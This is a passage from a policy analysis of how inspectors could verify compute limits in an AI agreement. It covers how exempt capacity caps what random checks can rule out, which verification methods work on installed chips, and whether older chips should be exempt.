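More checks shrink the second term but leave the first unchanged. The table shows the limit with exempt shares of zero, 1.5 percent (the share Plan A leaves outside audited sites) and 20 percent (the share in the imaginary state with 1,000,000 H100-equivalents).

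| Clean checks | Nothing exempt | 1.5% exempt | 20% exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 2.5% | 20.8% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1.6% | 20.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1.5% | 20.0% |

If 20 percent of capacity is exempt, the exemption becomes the larger source of uncertainty after about a dozen clean checks. If 1.5 percent is exempt, this takes about 200. After that, an inspectorate with money to spend would usually learn more by opening part of the exempt capacity to inspection than by checking more of the rest. The state with 20 percent exempt also has 100,000 undeclared H100-equivalents, which can't be checked either and raise the uncheckable share to 30 percent.

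This is an upper limit on cheating, not an estimate of it. There may be no cheating at the exempt sites, and other evidence could lower the limit. For instance, if power records show that half of the exempt chips were switched off all year, those chips no longer count towards e.

### Fitting the methods to installed chips

Most of these methods use software or devices attached to cables and network links, so they do not require new chips. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya argues that taps can be fitted to any AI data center, either at its edge or on its internal network.

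| Method | Can it use installed chips? | Tests so far | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chip's own readings | Yes, on Nvidia chips | Nine chip models, with disguises | Protection from tampering by the operator |
| Current probe | Yes | One H200, with disguises | Tests on many chips at once |
| Site power meter | Yes | Simulation, with disguises | Data from a real site |
| Traffic gateway | Yes | Simulation | A working device and physical guards |
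| Recomputing inference | Yes | Three open models, mostly honest errors | Shared seeds and preferably matching chips |
| Memory wiping | Yes, with special software | Raspberry Pi, speed tests with H200s | Faster disk wiping |
| Meter inside the chip | Mostly no | No working prototype | New chip designs |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that meters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Engineers could adapt the H100's existing debugging counters sooner, but those would provide weak evidence if the operator were determined to evade them.

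In his working draft, Cankaya aims for a system built from off-the-shelf parts that could go into existing data centers within weeks or months and cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 percent. No one has shown that a complete system can meet these goals. He also assumes continuous physical monitoring by cameras, sensors or even vetted guards of diverse backgrounds. A government that refuses to let inspectors visit a military site is unlikely to accept such monitoring there, so the exemptions that weaken sampling most may also be the hardest to make up for with equipment.

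### What this means for exempting older chips

These tests give little support to exempting old chips until verification technology is ready for them. The A100 was already five years old when Karvonen and colleagues used it to test recomputation, and power meters and traffic gateways do not depend on a chip's age. If inspectors can apply these methods to new chips, they can probably apply them to most old ones.

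The argument is stronger if the agreement relies on meters inside the chip, which most old chips will never have. By the estimate above, these meters are five and a half to eight years from widespread use. If a tenth of the remaining chips fail each year, 43 to 56 percent of today's chips would still work by then. An exemption that lasted until the old chips wore out would therefore be much longer than one that ended when a site received external equipment.

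Old chips create a practical problem for recomputation, because inspectors can detect small changes more easily when they use the same type of chip as the operator. The inspectorate should stock each common older model before manufacturers stop selling it. It could buy the chips from owners who are upgrading, which would also take some old chips out of circulation.

A temporary exemption could be limited to the checks that are not yet possible. While a site waited for its gateway, inspectors could still count its chips and install a power meter. The owner could leave unneeded chips switched off. Recomputation can only cover work done after recording starts, so the longer the delay, the more work inspectors may never be able to check.

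The exemption should end at each site when the equipment is installed, with a deadline for owners who keep postponing the work. The largest exempt sites should get the equipment first. If the imaginary state fitted gateways to half of its exempt capacity in the first year, the smallest violation that random checks could rule out would fall from 20 to 10 percent of capacity, which no number of extra checks at the other sites could achieve.
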